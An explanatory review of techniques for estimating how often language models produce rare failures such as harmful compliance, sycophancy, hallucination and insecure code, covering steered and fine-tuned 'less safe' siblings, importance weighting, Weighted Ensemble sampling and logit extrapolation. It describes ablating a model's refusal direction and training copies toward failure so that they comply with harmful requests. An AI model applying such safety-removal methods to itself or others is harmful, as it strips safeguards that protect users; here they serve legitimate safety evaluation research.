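Angell and colleagues keep the importance weights under control by making a sibling that differs from the deployed model no more than necessary. They start with activation steering, and for harmful requests they use the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues identified. They compute candidate directions from activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, taken at many layers and token positions just before the reply begins. They then use other prompts to choose a direction whose removal makes the model comply with harmful requests but has little effect on its responses to harmless ones.

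As the model writes, the program removes a fraction λ of the activations' component along this direction. Setting λ = 1 has the same effect as abliteration. Angell and colleagues often use a smaller value, because stronger steering makes the weights more uneven.

The program can then mix the steered model with the deployed model at every token:

Q_mixed = (1 − α) · Q_steered + α · P.

This formula averages probabilities, not logits. Q_mixed is therefore never smaller than α · P, so the mixture gives some probability to everything the deployed model can write, and no token's ratio can exceed 1/α. With α = 0.5, each token can at most double the weight. This doesn't solve the length problem, because 300 tokens could still double the weight 300 times.

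Switching models partway through a reply limits the effect of its length. The deployed model takes over after a set number of tokens and finishes the reply. From then on, each token is sampled with the deployed model's own probability, so the remaining ratios are all 1. If the switch comes after 20 tokens, a steady 5% difference per token multiplies to about 2.7 instead of two million.

Switching to the deployed model partway through a reply suits refusals, which often depend on the reply's first few words. Angell and colleagues print two replies from Llama-3.1-8B to a request about forged identity documents, a refusal that begins "I can't provide" and a harmful reply that begins "I can provide". Switching would probably help less with a failure that develops gradually over a long reply. The deployed model can also go back to refusing once it takes over, which leaves fewer failures in the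 sample.

Angell and colleagues choose the steering strength, the mixing share and the switching point together, with a technique called the cross-entropy method. They generate a pool of rollouts using randomly chosen settings and have the judge label them. For each candidate combination of settings φ, they compute

score(φ) = −(1/k) Σ w(yᵢ) h(yᵢ) log Q_φ(yᵢ),

where k is the number of rollouts in the pool and w is the deployed model's probability divided by the probability under the settings that produced the pool. The lowest score wins. A low score means that these settings give high probability to the failures that matter most in the deployed model.

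Testing a new combination takes no new rollouts, since the program only has to compute that combination's probabilities for existing text. The method looks for the settings with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ideal sibling. According to Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule, these settings need the fewest rollouts. But the program estimates the divergence by importance sampling, so the estimate can be wrong if the pool contains few failures or very uneven weights.

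For harmful requests, Angell and colleagues choose the settings using 10% of the prompts, then apply the same settings to every prompt given to a model. This saves work, but the best settings for one request may be poor for another.

### How accurate the steered estimates were

In their main test, Angell and colleagues used the same five open-weight models and 313 harmful requests as in their repeated-sampling experiment. For each prompt, they drew 1,000 rollouts from the chosen sibling and compared the estimate with the failure rate in 10,000 direct rollouts. Most of the estimates were close to the directly measured rates, and they converged faster than direct sampling did. When they compared steering strengths using 500 rollouts per prompt, the settings chosen by the cross-entropy method had the lowest error for every model.

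They also tested two failures that can occur in response to an innocent question. Sycophancy is excessive agreement with the user, such as with someone who calls the nine-to-five working day outdated. Hallucination is made-up information, such as a description of the mating habits of the "Pacific Tree Octopus", an animal that doesn't exist.

The tests used 20 leading prompts for each behaviour, with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. To find the steering vector, the researchers compared replies written under an instruction to show the behaviour with replies written under an ordinary instruction to be helpful. They then added this vector to the activations while the model generated its replies. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 100 for the behaviour and for coherence, and a reply counted as a failure if it scored at least 50 on both.

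Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer of the two failures. Across the benchmarks, Angell and colleagues report that it matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate a rate of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 direct samples would contain no failure about 95% of the time. Importance sampling reduces computation by less than it reduces the number of samples, because both the sibling and the deployed model have to process each sampled text.

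The reference values are too imprecise to confirm that estimates are accurate at the lowest rates. A reference of 1 in 1,000 is based on ten failures, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 in 2,100 to 1 in 540. At 1 in 10,000, the reference is based on a single failure and the interval runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800, so an estimate that differed from the reference by a factor of ten could still be right.

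Angell and colleagues also left out every prompt for which the 10,000 direct rollouts contained no failure. For Olmo-3-7B, this removes about 257 of the 313 prompts, the ones where direct sampling is least useful. It also distorts the comparison on the prompts that remain. Suppose the true failure rate at a prompt is 1 in 100,000. Then 10,000 rollouts have about a one in ten chance of including a failure. If they do, the reference value will be at least 1 in 10,000, and a perfect estimate will look at least ten times too low.

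The tests are therefore good evidence for the method at failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and above, weaker evidence at 1 in 10,000, and almost no evidence below that. For one prompt, Angell and colleagues estimate that Phi-4 gives a harmful reply 5 times in a trillion. A tester would need about 200 billion direct rollouts to expect one failure at that rate. The estimate might be correct, or it might be too low because the samples from the less safe model didn't include the replies that make up most of the true rate.

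### Training a copy toward the failure

Angell and colleagues need examples of the behaviour to compute a steering vector, and some failures to choose their settings. For extremely rare failures, finding these can be as hard as the original problem. Yang and colleagues' method, Iterative Unalignment, starts without any. They use a small set of extra parameters to train a copy of the model toward the failure, while a penalty keeps the copy close to the original.

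When a failure is very rare, the judge labels nearly every rollout as safe, so the training has almost nothing to learn from. Yang and colleagues therefore guide the search with a separate score, the surrogate. If the event is that a certain word appears, the surrogate is the average log-probability the copy gives that word at each step. This average can increase long before the word first appears. The surrogate affects only the training, and the final estimate still uses the judge's labels to count failures.

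In the single-word tests, each copy goes through 300 training steps:

1. The current copy writes 128 rollouts.
2. The program computes the surrogate, the weights and the penalty for these rollouts.
3. It changes the extra parameters to increase

   average surrogate − λ × average penalty.

4. It adjusts λ, which here is the strength of the penalty.

After training, the researchers draw fresh rollouts from the finished copy and reweight them in the usual way.

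The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the copy's next-token probabilities and the original model's, summed over the steps of a rollout. It covers every possible next token, including those the copy didn't choose. Yang and colleagues considered penalising uneven weights directly, since these cause the variance. But the largest weights belong to failures the copy rarely writes, so a batch of 128 rollouts usually misses them and the weights look more even than they are.

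The program uses the effective sample size to set λ. While fewer than 10% of rollouts contain the event, it computes the effective sample size over the whole batch, with a target of 0.5% of the batch size. Once the event is more common, it uses only the rollouts that contain the event, with a target of 10% of their number. The program raises λ when the effective sample size is below the target, which holds the copy closer to the original, and lowers λ when it is above the target, which lets the copy move further toward the event.

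If the penalty is too weak, the copy concentrates on a few ways of producing the event, which can make the estimates far too low. The event remains rare if the penalty is too strong, so researchers gain little from using the copy.

### What the 319 test events were

Yang and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and on a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion. Each model continued a story prompt for 10 to 50 tokens. The researchers tried 319 combinations of model, output length and event.

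| Event | Number | What has to happen | Rarest reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single token | 246 | A chosen word or fragment appears | About 1 in a billion |
| Ordered words | 5 | Three chosen words appear in order, with gaps allowed | 1 in 800,000 |
| Unordered words | 5 | Three chosen words appear in any order | 1 in 270,000 |
| Profanity | 63 | A classifier's profanity score exceeds a threshold | 1 in 16,000 |

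The profanity events are the closest to a safety failure, but they depend on a simple classifier that adds up a score for each word and ignores word order. The other 256 events are artificial, such as the word "Sorceress" appearing in a 50-token story or GPT-2 Small writing "ThumbnailImage", a piece of computer code. GPT-2 Small also never had safety training, so its copies are more likely to write the chosen text but no less safe than the original.

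Yang and colleagues chose artificial events because they could measure the true rates. For a single token, they generated ordinary rollouts and added up the probability the model gave to that token at each step until it first appeared. Every rollout contributes to the result, even if the token never appears. With about a million rollouts, they measured a rate of 4 in a billion with a standard error of 0.7%. Counting the rollouts where the token appears would take about 100 billion rollouts to measure a rate of 1 in a billion to within 10%.

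These reference values are far better than those available to Angell and colleagues, but the events they describe matter much less. The calculation works because the event is complete as soon as one known token appears. No similar shortcut exists when a judge has to read a whole reply to decide whether it is harmful.

### Gains before and after training costs

Yang and colleagues counted the rollouts each method needed for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true rate, p. Direct sampling meets this loose standard with about 3/p rollouts, in line with the 3/n rule.

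Averaged over ten single-token events with rates between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, direct sampling from GPT-2 Small would need about 92 million 50-token rollouts per estimate, while Iterative Unalignment needed about 1,100 after training. Including training, Iterative Unalignment took about 37 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with about 25 days for direct sampling, making it about 950 times faster. For events in this range of rates, the average speedup was above 800 times at all three output lengths and every reported accuracy level.

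The gain is smaller for more common events, because training costs the same however rare the event is. The results for three-word events in 10-token outputs show how much this matters:

| Event | True rate | Direct rollouts | Rollouts from the trained copy | Gain including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the", "was", "and" in order | 2.6 in 1,000 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 times |
| "a", "the", "king" in order | 3.0 in 100,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 times |
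| "the", "was", "connect" in order | 1.3 in a million | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 times |
| "the", "was", "connect" in any order | 3.7 in a million | 804,821 | 4,096 | 11 times |

A gain below 1 means direct sampling is more efficient. For "the", "was" and "and", direct sampling is about 60 times more efficient. Iterative Unalignment is as efficient as direct sampling near a rate of 3 in 100,000, and it does worse when the words can appear in any order, since the copy then has to cover more ways of producing the event.

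All the profanity events are more common than this break-even rate. At the strictest threshold, estimating the rate for GPT-2 Small took 34,858 direct rollouts or 64 from a trained copy. Yang and colleagues measured 0.0046 seconds per direct rollout, so the direct rollouts would take about 160 seconds, while training a copy for a single-token event of the same length took 213 seconds. If training for profanity takes as long, direct sampling is slightly faster for a single estimate. The same calculation for Gemma-2 slightly favours direct sampling. The 800-fold gain therefore comes entirely from artificial events, and the events most like safety failures were too common for the method to save much time.

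The larger model also needed more rollouts. For 10-token outputs and rates between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, Gemma-2 needed about 1,400 from a trained copy, compared with about 350 for GPT-2 Small. Yang and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2's larger vocabulary (256,000 tokens, compared with about 50,000) might be one reason. Both models are much smaller than current commercial systems, and 50 tokens is only a few sentences.

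Yang and colleagues also trained steering vectors with the same surrogate and penalty, instead of changing the model's parameters. The full method kept more of its advantage as the required accuracy increased, so a more flexible sibling seems to give better estimates. They left out the steering method of Angell and colleagues on the grounds that it needs examples of the event, so this comparison doesn't show how well that method would have done.

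Estimating how often a real safety failure occurs would also require a good surrogate. For the single-token events, the surrogate rewarded the token that defined the event, but no such formula exists for a subtly deceptive reply. Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding something that the failure requires. If the failure is that an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes data, the surrogate could reward the delete command. In a preliminary test, they used a copy trained to write "connect" to estimate the probability of events that required other words as well, or allowed them instead. The error grew as the events became less closely related to "connect".

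## When the two models fail in different ways

Importance sampling can only reweight the failures that the less safety-trained sibling produces. If the deployed model usually fails in some other way, the estimate can be badly wrong even when the sibling fails in half of its rollouts.

The estimate is right on average as long as the sibling gives some probability to every failure the deployed model can produce. A single batch of practical size also needs good coverage to be useful. Coverage is the extent to which the failures sampled from the sibling include the ways the deployed model fails.

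Ideally, each kind of failure makes up the same share of failures in the less safety-trained sibling as in the deployed model. Yang and colleagues say that a sibling "under-covers" a failure if that share is much smaller in the sibling.

### An example with two insults

A toy example from an online discussion of these methods shows how bad this can get. Suppose a model fails when it insults the user. The deployed model writes "numbskull" once in a million rollouts and "buffoon" once in 100,000, so its true failure rate is 11 in a million. The sibling insults users far more often, writing "numbskull" in half of its rollouts but "buffoon" only once in a billion.

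| Insult | Deployed model | Sibling | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "numbskull" | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 2 | 0.000002 |
| "buffoon" | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 10,000 |

A batch of 1,000 rollouts from the sibling contains about 500 copies of "numbskull". The estimate is then 500 × 0.000002/1,000, or one in a million, which is eleven times too low. About one batch in a million also contains a "buffoon", and that single rollout adds 10,000/1,000 = 10 to the estimate, even though a probability can't exceed 1.

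The estimator is still unbiased. Over a million batches, nearly all the estimates are close to 0.000001. The one estimate near 10 adds 10/1,000,000 = 0.00001 to the average, which brings it to 0.000011, the true rate. Capping estimates at 1 would remove the impossible value but lower the average to about 0.000002. A tester who draws one batch will almost certainly get an underestimate.

Here the tester would do better without the sibling, because it produces "buffoon" on average only once in a billion rollouts, while the deployed model produces it once in 100,000.

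### Why the batch gives no warning

Every "numbskull" has the same weight, so the 500 failures have an effective sample size of 500, the maximum. A tester who calculates the relative error from this batch gets about 3%, but the true standard deviation of the estimate, which includes the rare batches with a "buffoon", is about 900 times the failure rate.

Checking the weights of all 1,000 rollouts, including the safe ones, would not reveal that "buffoon" was left out. The weights should average 1, and the omission lowers the expected average by only 0.00001.

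Yang and colleagues show the same effect in a simulated example, where the sibling concentrates on one side of the set of failures and most batches contain no failures from the other side.

### Coverage on code-security tasks

Reichherzer and colleagues measured coverage on five tasks from CWEval, a benchmark that tests whether the code a model writes works and is secure. A failure is a Python function that works but fails the security test. For each task, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write secure code, then made a sibling by mixing the logits of an earlier and a later checkpoint to reverse that training. They reweighted 1,024 rollouts from the sibling to estimate how often a checkpoint fails.

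To check the estimates, they also sampled directly from each checkpoint, using between 5,120 and about 200,000 rollouts. They then looked for each failure found this way among the failures they had sampled from the siblings. Two programs counted as the same if they matched after removing blank lines and spaces at the start and end of each line. Coverage is the share of these reference failures that had a match. In the insult example, coverage would be 1/11, or about 9%.

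Both reweighted estimates in the table use mixtures of the same two checkpoints, but with different strengths. Reichherzer and colleagues chose one strength by scanning unlabelled rollouts and the other by applying the cross-entropy method to labelled rollouts. An estimate of 1 would match the direct count.

| Task and checkpoint | Directly measured rate | Coverage | Estimate ÷ direct count, unlabelled scan | Estimate ÷ direct count, cross-entropy |
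|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, later | 1.2 in 10,000 | 0.00 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| YAML file, later (step 8) | 1.0 in 10,000 | 0.00 | 11 | 0.39 |
| YAML file, later (step 9) | 0.8 in 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.041 | 0.055 |
| Web token, later | 11 in 10,000 | 0.61 | 4.56 | 1.58 |
| Web token, earlier | 140 in 10,000 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 0.71 |
| Encryption, earlier | 39 in 10,000 | 0.90 | 1.32 | 1.55 |
| Key size, later | 0.9 in 10,000 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
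| YAML file, earlier | 43 in 10,000 | 0.96 | 1.37 | 1.22 |
| Text pattern, later | 1.9 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 1.08 | 0.70 |
| Text pattern, earlier | 290 in 10,000 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Key size, earlier | 72 in 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| YAML file, earlier (second fine-tune) | 81 in 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Where coverage was 0.94 or higher, every estimate was between 0.70 and 1.37 times the direct count. Both estimates for the later encryption checkpoint were more than 60 times too low. The first was a failure rate of about 1 in 640,000, while the directly measured rate was about 1 in 8,300.

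The estimate that was 11 times too high resembles the batch with a "buffoon", because one rare failure appeared in the sample by chance and its large weight dominated the result. The reference count for that checkpoint is also imprecise, since it is based on only five failures in 50,000 rollouts.

Rarity alone doesn't explain the errors. The later key-size checkpoint fails about as rarely as the later YAML checkpoints, but its coverage was 0.94 and both estimates were within 20% of the direct count.

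The 95% intervals were misleading too. Reichherzer and colleagues calculated them by repeatedly resampling the failures they had, which can't account for a form missing from the batch. For the later encryption checkpoint, the interval ran from 0.008 to 0.02 times the direct count, so it was narrow but entirely too low. For the estimate that was 11 times too high, it ran from 0.19 to 52 times. A wide interval is therefore a useful warning, but we can't infer much about coverage from a narrow one.

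Looking only at typical errors also hides the problem. For these functions, the median error of the scan-based estimates was a factor of 1.30, because most checkpoints had good coverage. Reichherzer and colleagues chose the tasks by hand and favoured failures that take several forms, so the results do not show how common poor coverage is in general.

### What remains after the training

The YAML task shows how two closely related models can come to fail differently. The model has to write a function that reads a file in YAML, a common format for settings, and converts it to another format. The expected mistake is using an unsafe loader, which can let a malicious file run code. Reichherzer and colleagues trained the model to choose the safe loader, and only the tokens for that choice counted in the training.

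After eight or nine training steps, every failure in the direct counts was a function that used the safe loader. These functions failed the security test because they didn't handle the error that the safe loader raises when it rejects a malicious file. Omitting this error handling breaks the benchmark's rule but doesn't show that the code is unsafe to run. Reversing the training makes the unsafe loader more common, but it probably has little effect on how often the error handling is missing.

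The same 1,024 rollouts gave an estimate 1.37 times the direct count for the checkpoint at step 6 and 11 times the direct count for the one at step 8. The sibling was identical in both cases. Coverage therefore depends on both models, and a sibling that works well for one version of a model may fail for the next. Good safety training may even make this worse. It removes the failures it was aimed at and leaves others, while a sibling made by reversing that training mostly brings back the failures it removed. (A sibling can also lack a failure that later training created.)

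Reweighting works much better when failures take a single form. In tests where the model wrote only one short expression, such as the comparison of secret tokens, estimates based on the cross-entropy method were off by a median factor of 1.19. Even there, moving the sibling too far from the deployed model could make an estimate miss an important failure. In a separate test on 35 failure rates, Reichherzer and colleagues increased the strength of the mixture well beyond the value they had chosen. The median error was only a factor of 1.33, but one estimate was 283 times too low. A single output had supplied 99.1% of that estimate at a slightly lower strength, and that output was missing from the batch at the higher strength.

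### What an auditor can check

An auditor usually can't calculate coverage, because that requires a collection of the deployed model's failures. Reichherzer and colleagues needed about 175,000 direct rollouts to collect 21 failures from the later encryption checkpoint. An auditor who has run that many rollouts already has a good estimate of the failure rate.

Even one real failure of the deployed model can reveal a gap in the samples. If a user reports that the model called them a buffoon, the auditor can run the reply through both models and calculate its weight, which is its probability under the deployed model divided by its probability under the less safety-trained one. A weight of 10,000, when every sampled failure has a weight of 0.000002, shows that the less safety-trained model produces this kind of failure too rarely for its samples to represent it well. A normal weight would be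 less informative, because the deployed model may also fail in ways nobody has reported.

Reichherzer and colleagues also compare the reweighted estimate with one made by extrapolating a trend from the same batch. A large gap between the two is a reason to distrust at least one of them.

### Using several siblings

A tester can reduce the risk of a missing form by sampling from several siblings that fail in different ways. The pooled weight of an output is

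w(y) = P(y) / [s₁Q₁(y) + s₂Q₂(y) + …],

where P(y) is its probability under the deployed model, Q₁ and Q₂ are the siblings' probabilities and s₁ and s₂ are the shares of rollouts drawn from each. Reichherzer and colleagues combine their labelled rollouts in this way when they choose a mixture strength.

Suppose the tester in the insult example finds another sibling that writes "buffoon" half of the time and almost never writes "numbskull". With 500 rollouts from each sibling, each insult has an average probability of about 0.25 across the two siblings. The weights are 0.000004 for "numbskull" and 0.00004 for "buffoon". The sample contains about 250 of each insult, so the estimate is close to 11 in a million, with a relative error of about 4%.

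The tester needs to divide by the average probability across the siblings, because dividing by the probability under whichever sibling wrote the output would still give a "buffoon" from the original sibling a weight of 10,000.

Each extra sibling adds computation, because every sampled failure has to go through all the siblings as well as the deployed model. The siblings must also differ in which failures they tend to write. Reichherzer and colleagues used different mixture strengths for their two estimates on the encryption task, but both mixtures came from the same pair of checkpoints, and both estimates were far too low. They suggest that activation steering might find failures that their mixtures rarely write, but they did not test this.

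Training a sibling toward a broader goal can also help. Yang and colleagues advise using a training score that is high for every form of the failure, even if it is also high for some harmless outputs. Those outputs only waste rollouts. If the score is low for a real form of the failure, training can make that form rarer in the sibling, and the penalty that keeps the sibling close to the original model can't reliably restore it.

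### Mixing in the deployed model

The tester can also sample some replies from the deployed model. For each rollout, a program picks the sibling or the deployed model at random and uses it for the whole reply. If it picks the deployed model half the time, no reply can have a weight above 2, however long it is. The token-by-token mixture that Angell and colleagues use allows much larger weights on long replies.

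In the insult example, this half-and-half mixture writes "buffoon" about once in 200,000 rollouts. A batch of 1,000 rollouts that contains one such rollout gives an estimate of about 0.002, which is far too high but is at least a possible probability. The other 99.5% of batches still give estimates of about one in a million.

Mixing therefore limits the damage from poor coverage, but finding the missing form can still take many rollouts. In the worst case, the tester needs about twice as many rollouts as direct sampling for the same precision, which is too many if the failure is already too rare for direct sampling.

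Another of Angell and colleagues' techniques, switching from the sibling to the deployed model partway through a reply, can help more when different failures start in the same way. Suppose the deployed model rarely begins a reply with "You are a", but often continues with an insult once it has. If the sibling writes those three words and the deployed model finishes the reply, "buffoon" will appear ten times as often as "numbskull", as it does in the deployed model's own replies. This doesn't help if the two insults have different beginnings and the sibling writes only one of them.

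### Weighted Ensemble sampling

Some methods sample only from the deployed model, which avoids the problem of a less safety-trained version failing in different ways. One is Weighted Ensemble sampling, which Huber and Kim introduced in 1996 to simulate how protein molecules meet. Liu, Didier and colleagues adapted it to language models in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. Their version devotes more of the sampling to partial replies that seem likely to end in failure.

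The program starts with N empty replies, each with a weight of 1/N. These weights are shares of probability, not ratios between two models. The program then repeats three steps:

1. **Extend.** The deployed model adds a few tokens to each partial reply. The weights stay the same.
2. **Group.** The program puts partial replies that seem about equally likely to end in failure into the same group.
3. **Resample.** The program gives each group about the same number of places. It fills them by drawing replies from the group at random, in proportion to their weights, and may draw the same reply several times. It then divides the group's total weight equally among the drawn replies.

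When the replies are complete, the judge labels them, and the estimate is the total weight of the failures.

Suppose there are 1,000 partial replies, and 10 of them look suspicious. Together, these ten have a weight of 0.01. After resampling, there are 500 suspicious replies with a weight of 0.00002 each and 500 ordinary ones with a weight of 0.00198 each. If a fifth of the suspicious replies end in failure, they contribute 100 × 0.00002 = 0.002. Direct sampling would give the same result on average, but from about two failures instead of 100. (The 100 failures are less informative than 100 independent ones, because they all grew from the same ten beginnings.)

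The estimate is unbiased no matter how the program groups the replies. In the insult example, if hostile beginnings get their own group, the program makes more copies of them, and the deployed model then generates the insult with its own probabilities. But if "buffoon" usually follows a friendly beginning, those replies stay in the large ordinary group, and the method may do worse than direct sampling.

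The program can group replies by the judge's score for the text so far, but the first few words often give the judge little information. Liu, Didier and colleagues therefore also tried grouping replies by the model's internal activations at first and by the judge's score later.

### How well Weighted Ensemble worked

In one test, Liu and colleagues estimated how often a model with 33 million parameters continues a children's story with toxic text. For one prompt, direct sampling gave a rate of about 12.4 in a million. They allowed each method 14,336 samples per estimate and repeated the estimates dozens of times. A method's gain is the number of samples direct sampling would need for the same precision, divided by the number the method used.

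| Method | Average estimate, per million | Standard deviation of one estimate, per million | Gain over direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Ensemble, activations and then judge's score | 12.9 | 20 | 2.2 |
| Weighted Ensemble, judge's score only | 18.6 | 48 | 0.38 |
| Weighted Ensemble, random groups | 21.4 | 70 | 0.18 |
| Importance sampling from a steered model | 16.7 | 37 | 0.6 |

The gain for importance sampling is calculated from its standard deviation, as the other gains are. Only the first method in the table was more precise than direct sampling, and it was the best of several versions. Another version, which used different activations, had a gain of 1.01. Even the best version had a standard deviation larger than the failure rate, so a tester could learn little more than the rough size of the rate from a single estimate.

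The averages can't be used to rank the methods, because the reference rate comes from only about 13 failures in a million direct rollouts and so has a relative error of nearly 30%.

The researchers also tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests from StrongREJECT, with 1,024 samples per estimate and five repetitions:

| Category of request | Direct sampling, 10,000 rollouts | Weighted Ensemble | Importance sampling from a steered model |
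|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.8% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.31% | 0.57% |

Weighted Ensemble was closer to the direct rate in all three categories. But these failures are not very rare. In the first two categories, 1,024 direct rollouts would contain about 27 and 39 failures, enough for a usable estimate from direct sampling alone. The experiment doesn't show how Weighted Ensemble would perform on a safety-trained model that fails once in a million rollouts.

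Weighted Ensemble had its clearest advantage over importance sampling when the researchers changed the definition of failure after sampling. They first estimated how often a story's toxicity score was at least 5, then lowered the threshold to 3 and reused the same samples. Direct sampling showed that this raised the failure rate from 44 to 289 in a million. For the lower threshold, Weighted Ensemble gave an estimate of about 285 in a million, while importance sampling from the steered model gave 121. The researchers had tuned the steered model to write the most toxic stories, so its samples included too few of the milder ones that now counted as failures.

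Weighted Ensemble needs no training, and the researchers report that it took less time than the methods that must first learn where to sample. The version that uses activations requires access to the model's internals. A tester without this access can group replies by the judge's score alone, but must still be able to pause a reply, copy it and continue it.

### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Ideally, the tester would group or copy partial replies by the probability that each will end in failure. Calculating this probability requires summing over every possible continuation, and GPT-2 Small has about 10⁴⁷ possible 10-token outputs, according to Yang and colleagues. For an empty reply, the probability is the failure rate that the tester wants to know.

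In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) train a "twist function" to estimate how likely each partial reply is to end in a failure. The program extends many replies at once, copies those with high scores, drops many with low scores, and adjusts the weights to correct for the copying and dropping. With a perfect twist function, the partial replies at every step would have the same proportions as the beginnings of the deployed model's failures, so coverage would also be perfect.

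A learned twist function can reintroduce the coverage problem. When the judge only labels replies as failures or non-failures, training the function requires examples of failures, and a function trained only on failures containing "numbskull" may give low scores to replies that lead to "buffoon". In the toxic-story test, one estimate from this method had a standard deviation of 43 in a million, compared with about 29 for direct sampling with the same budget. For the illegal-goods requests, the twist method found no failures in any of its five runs.

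A multilevel version, which Liu, Wu and colleagues proposed in 2026, combines twist functions with a series of easier targets. Parulekar and Liu (2026) explain the underlying idea in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, where they apply it to a model's activations instead of its replies. If a failure is a score of at least τ, and L₁, L₂ and so on are increasing thresholds that end at τ, then

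P(score ≥ τ) = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂ | score ≥ L₁) × … × P(score ≥ τ | score ≥ the threshold before τ).

If one in ten outputs reaches the first threshold, and one in ten outputs that reach a threshold also reaches the next, six thresholds are enough to measure a rate of one in a million. No step requires sampling an event rarer than one in ten, but at each threshold the program has to generate new samples that resemble the deployed model's outputs above it.

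This requires a judge that gives graded scores, because a yes-or-no judge has no intermediate thresholds. The scores also have to rise gradually for every form of the failure. If replies that end in "buffoon" look harmless until the last word, a program that discards low-scoring partial replies will rarely keep one long enough for the insult to appear.

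## Extrapolating from versions where failures are common

An importance-sampling estimate depends on how likely the deployed model was to write each sampled failure. Extrapolation instead uses the trend in failure rates across models. Researchers measure the failure rate in models that lie between the deployed model and a less safety-trained version, or beyond that version, where failures are common enough to count. They then extend the trend to the deployed model.

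### A series of models from two

Mixing logits turns two models into such a series:

z_t = z_deployed + t · (z_sibling − z_deployed).

The number t is the distance from the deployed model, which is at t = 0, while the sibling is at t = 1. (The two main papers on extrapolation use other scales. In Pernice and Aranguri's notation t is 1 − α, and in Reichherzer and colleagues' it is α + 1.)

For any two possible next tokens u and v, the logarithm of their odds changes linearly with t:

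log [P_t(u)/P_t(v)] = log [P₀(u)/P₀(v)] + t · [d(u) − d(v)],

where d(u) = log P₁(u) − log P₀(u) is the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for token u.

Suppose a model either complies or refuses with its first token. The deployed model complies once in a million times, and its less safety-trained sibling complies nine times in ten. Mixing their logits equally (t = 0.5) gives a compliance rate of about 0.3%, whereas averaging their probabilities would give 45%. Varying t moves the failure rate through all the orders of magnitude between the two models' rates, so researchers can choose how rare a failure to measure.

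Developers often train a model to maximise a reward minus β times its divergence from the starting model. In theory, the best models for different values of β are all mixtures of the starting model and a single trained one. If the deployed model was trained with penalty β, the in-between model at t corresponds to one trained with penalty β/(1 − t), so t = 0.5 corresponds to doubling the penalty. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used the same series to find out how strong this penalty should be.

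This result holds exactly only for a mixture of the probabilities of whole outputs, which nobody can compute because it requires a sum over every possible output. Mixing logits one token at a time approximates it. Liu, Guo and colleagues found that the approximate models behaved much like models retrained with the corresponding penalty. In one of their examples, a user asks how to make a fake credit card. The reply at t = 1 gives instructions, and the reply at t = 0 strongly advises against it. The mixture's reply at t = 5/6 condemns criminal activity but then offers a general overview.

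### Extending a line

Suppose a mixed model fails in 10% of rollouts at t = 0.4 and in 1% at t = 0.3. The rate falls tenfold when t falls by 0.1, so a straight line on a logarithmic scale predicts a rate of 1 in 100,000 for the deployed model, at t = 0. If the slope is 20% gentler below t = 0.3, the deployed model's rate is instead about 4 in 100,000. Measurements at t = 0.3 and above can't reveal the change in slope.

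Chance can cause larger errors. With 100 rollouts at each setting, a rate of 1% means a single failure. If one more rollout fails, the measured rate at t = 0.3 is 2%, the line falls only fivefold over each 0.1, and the estimate becomes 16 in 100,000. Drawing more rollouts at the same settings can reduce this error, but it doesn't help if the line bends further down.

### Logit Path Extrapolation

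In May 2026, Pernice and Aranguri tested this approach, which they call Logit Path Extrapolation, on the small open-weight model Qwen 3 4B. An abliterated copy served as the sibling. They used 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and counted a reply as a failure if GPT-5.4-mini judged that it complied.

For each request, a program follows these steps:

1. Starting at t = 0.05 and increasing t by 0.05 each time, it draws 10 rollouts per setting until at least half of them comply.
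2. It then works back toward t = 0, drawing a larger number of rollouts per setting (between 13 and 100 in the experiments), and stops when none comply.
3. It fits a straight line to the logarithms of the compliance rates, using settings with compliance below 50%, and extends the line to t = 0.

If fewer than two settings produce any compliance, the program outputs a default rate of one in a million. This happened for fewer than 1 in 100 requests on average.

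If half the rollouts comply at t = 0.6, the search tries 12 settings and takes 120 rollouts. Measuring six settings with 100 rollouts each then brings the total to 720. Each token requires running both models, so the saving in computation is about half the saving in rollouts.

The stopping rule probably makes the line slightly too flat, which raises the estimate at t = 0. If the true compliance rate at some setting is 1 in 200, a batch of 100 rollouts either contains no compliance and the program leaves that setting out, or it gives a rate of at least 1 in 100. The lowest measured rates therefore tend to be too high.

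### Sorting requests is easier than measuring rates

Pernice and Aranguri report that their method needs up to 30 times fewer rollouts than direct sampling. This figure measures how well the method sorts requests, not how accurately it estimates their failure rates.

They had 100,000 direct rollouts for every request. They set aside the requests for which the model complied within 100 rollouts, then split the rest into those with at least one compliance in 100,000 rollouts and those with none. They scored each method by its AUROC, which is the probability that it gives a higher estimate to a random request from the first group than to a random request from the second. The AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random guessing.

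Extrapolation using 100 rollouts at every setting matched the AUROC of direct sampling with 20 times fewer rollouts. Using only 10 rollouts per setting in the search raised this factor to 28, and varying the number used for the fit raised it to as much as 30.

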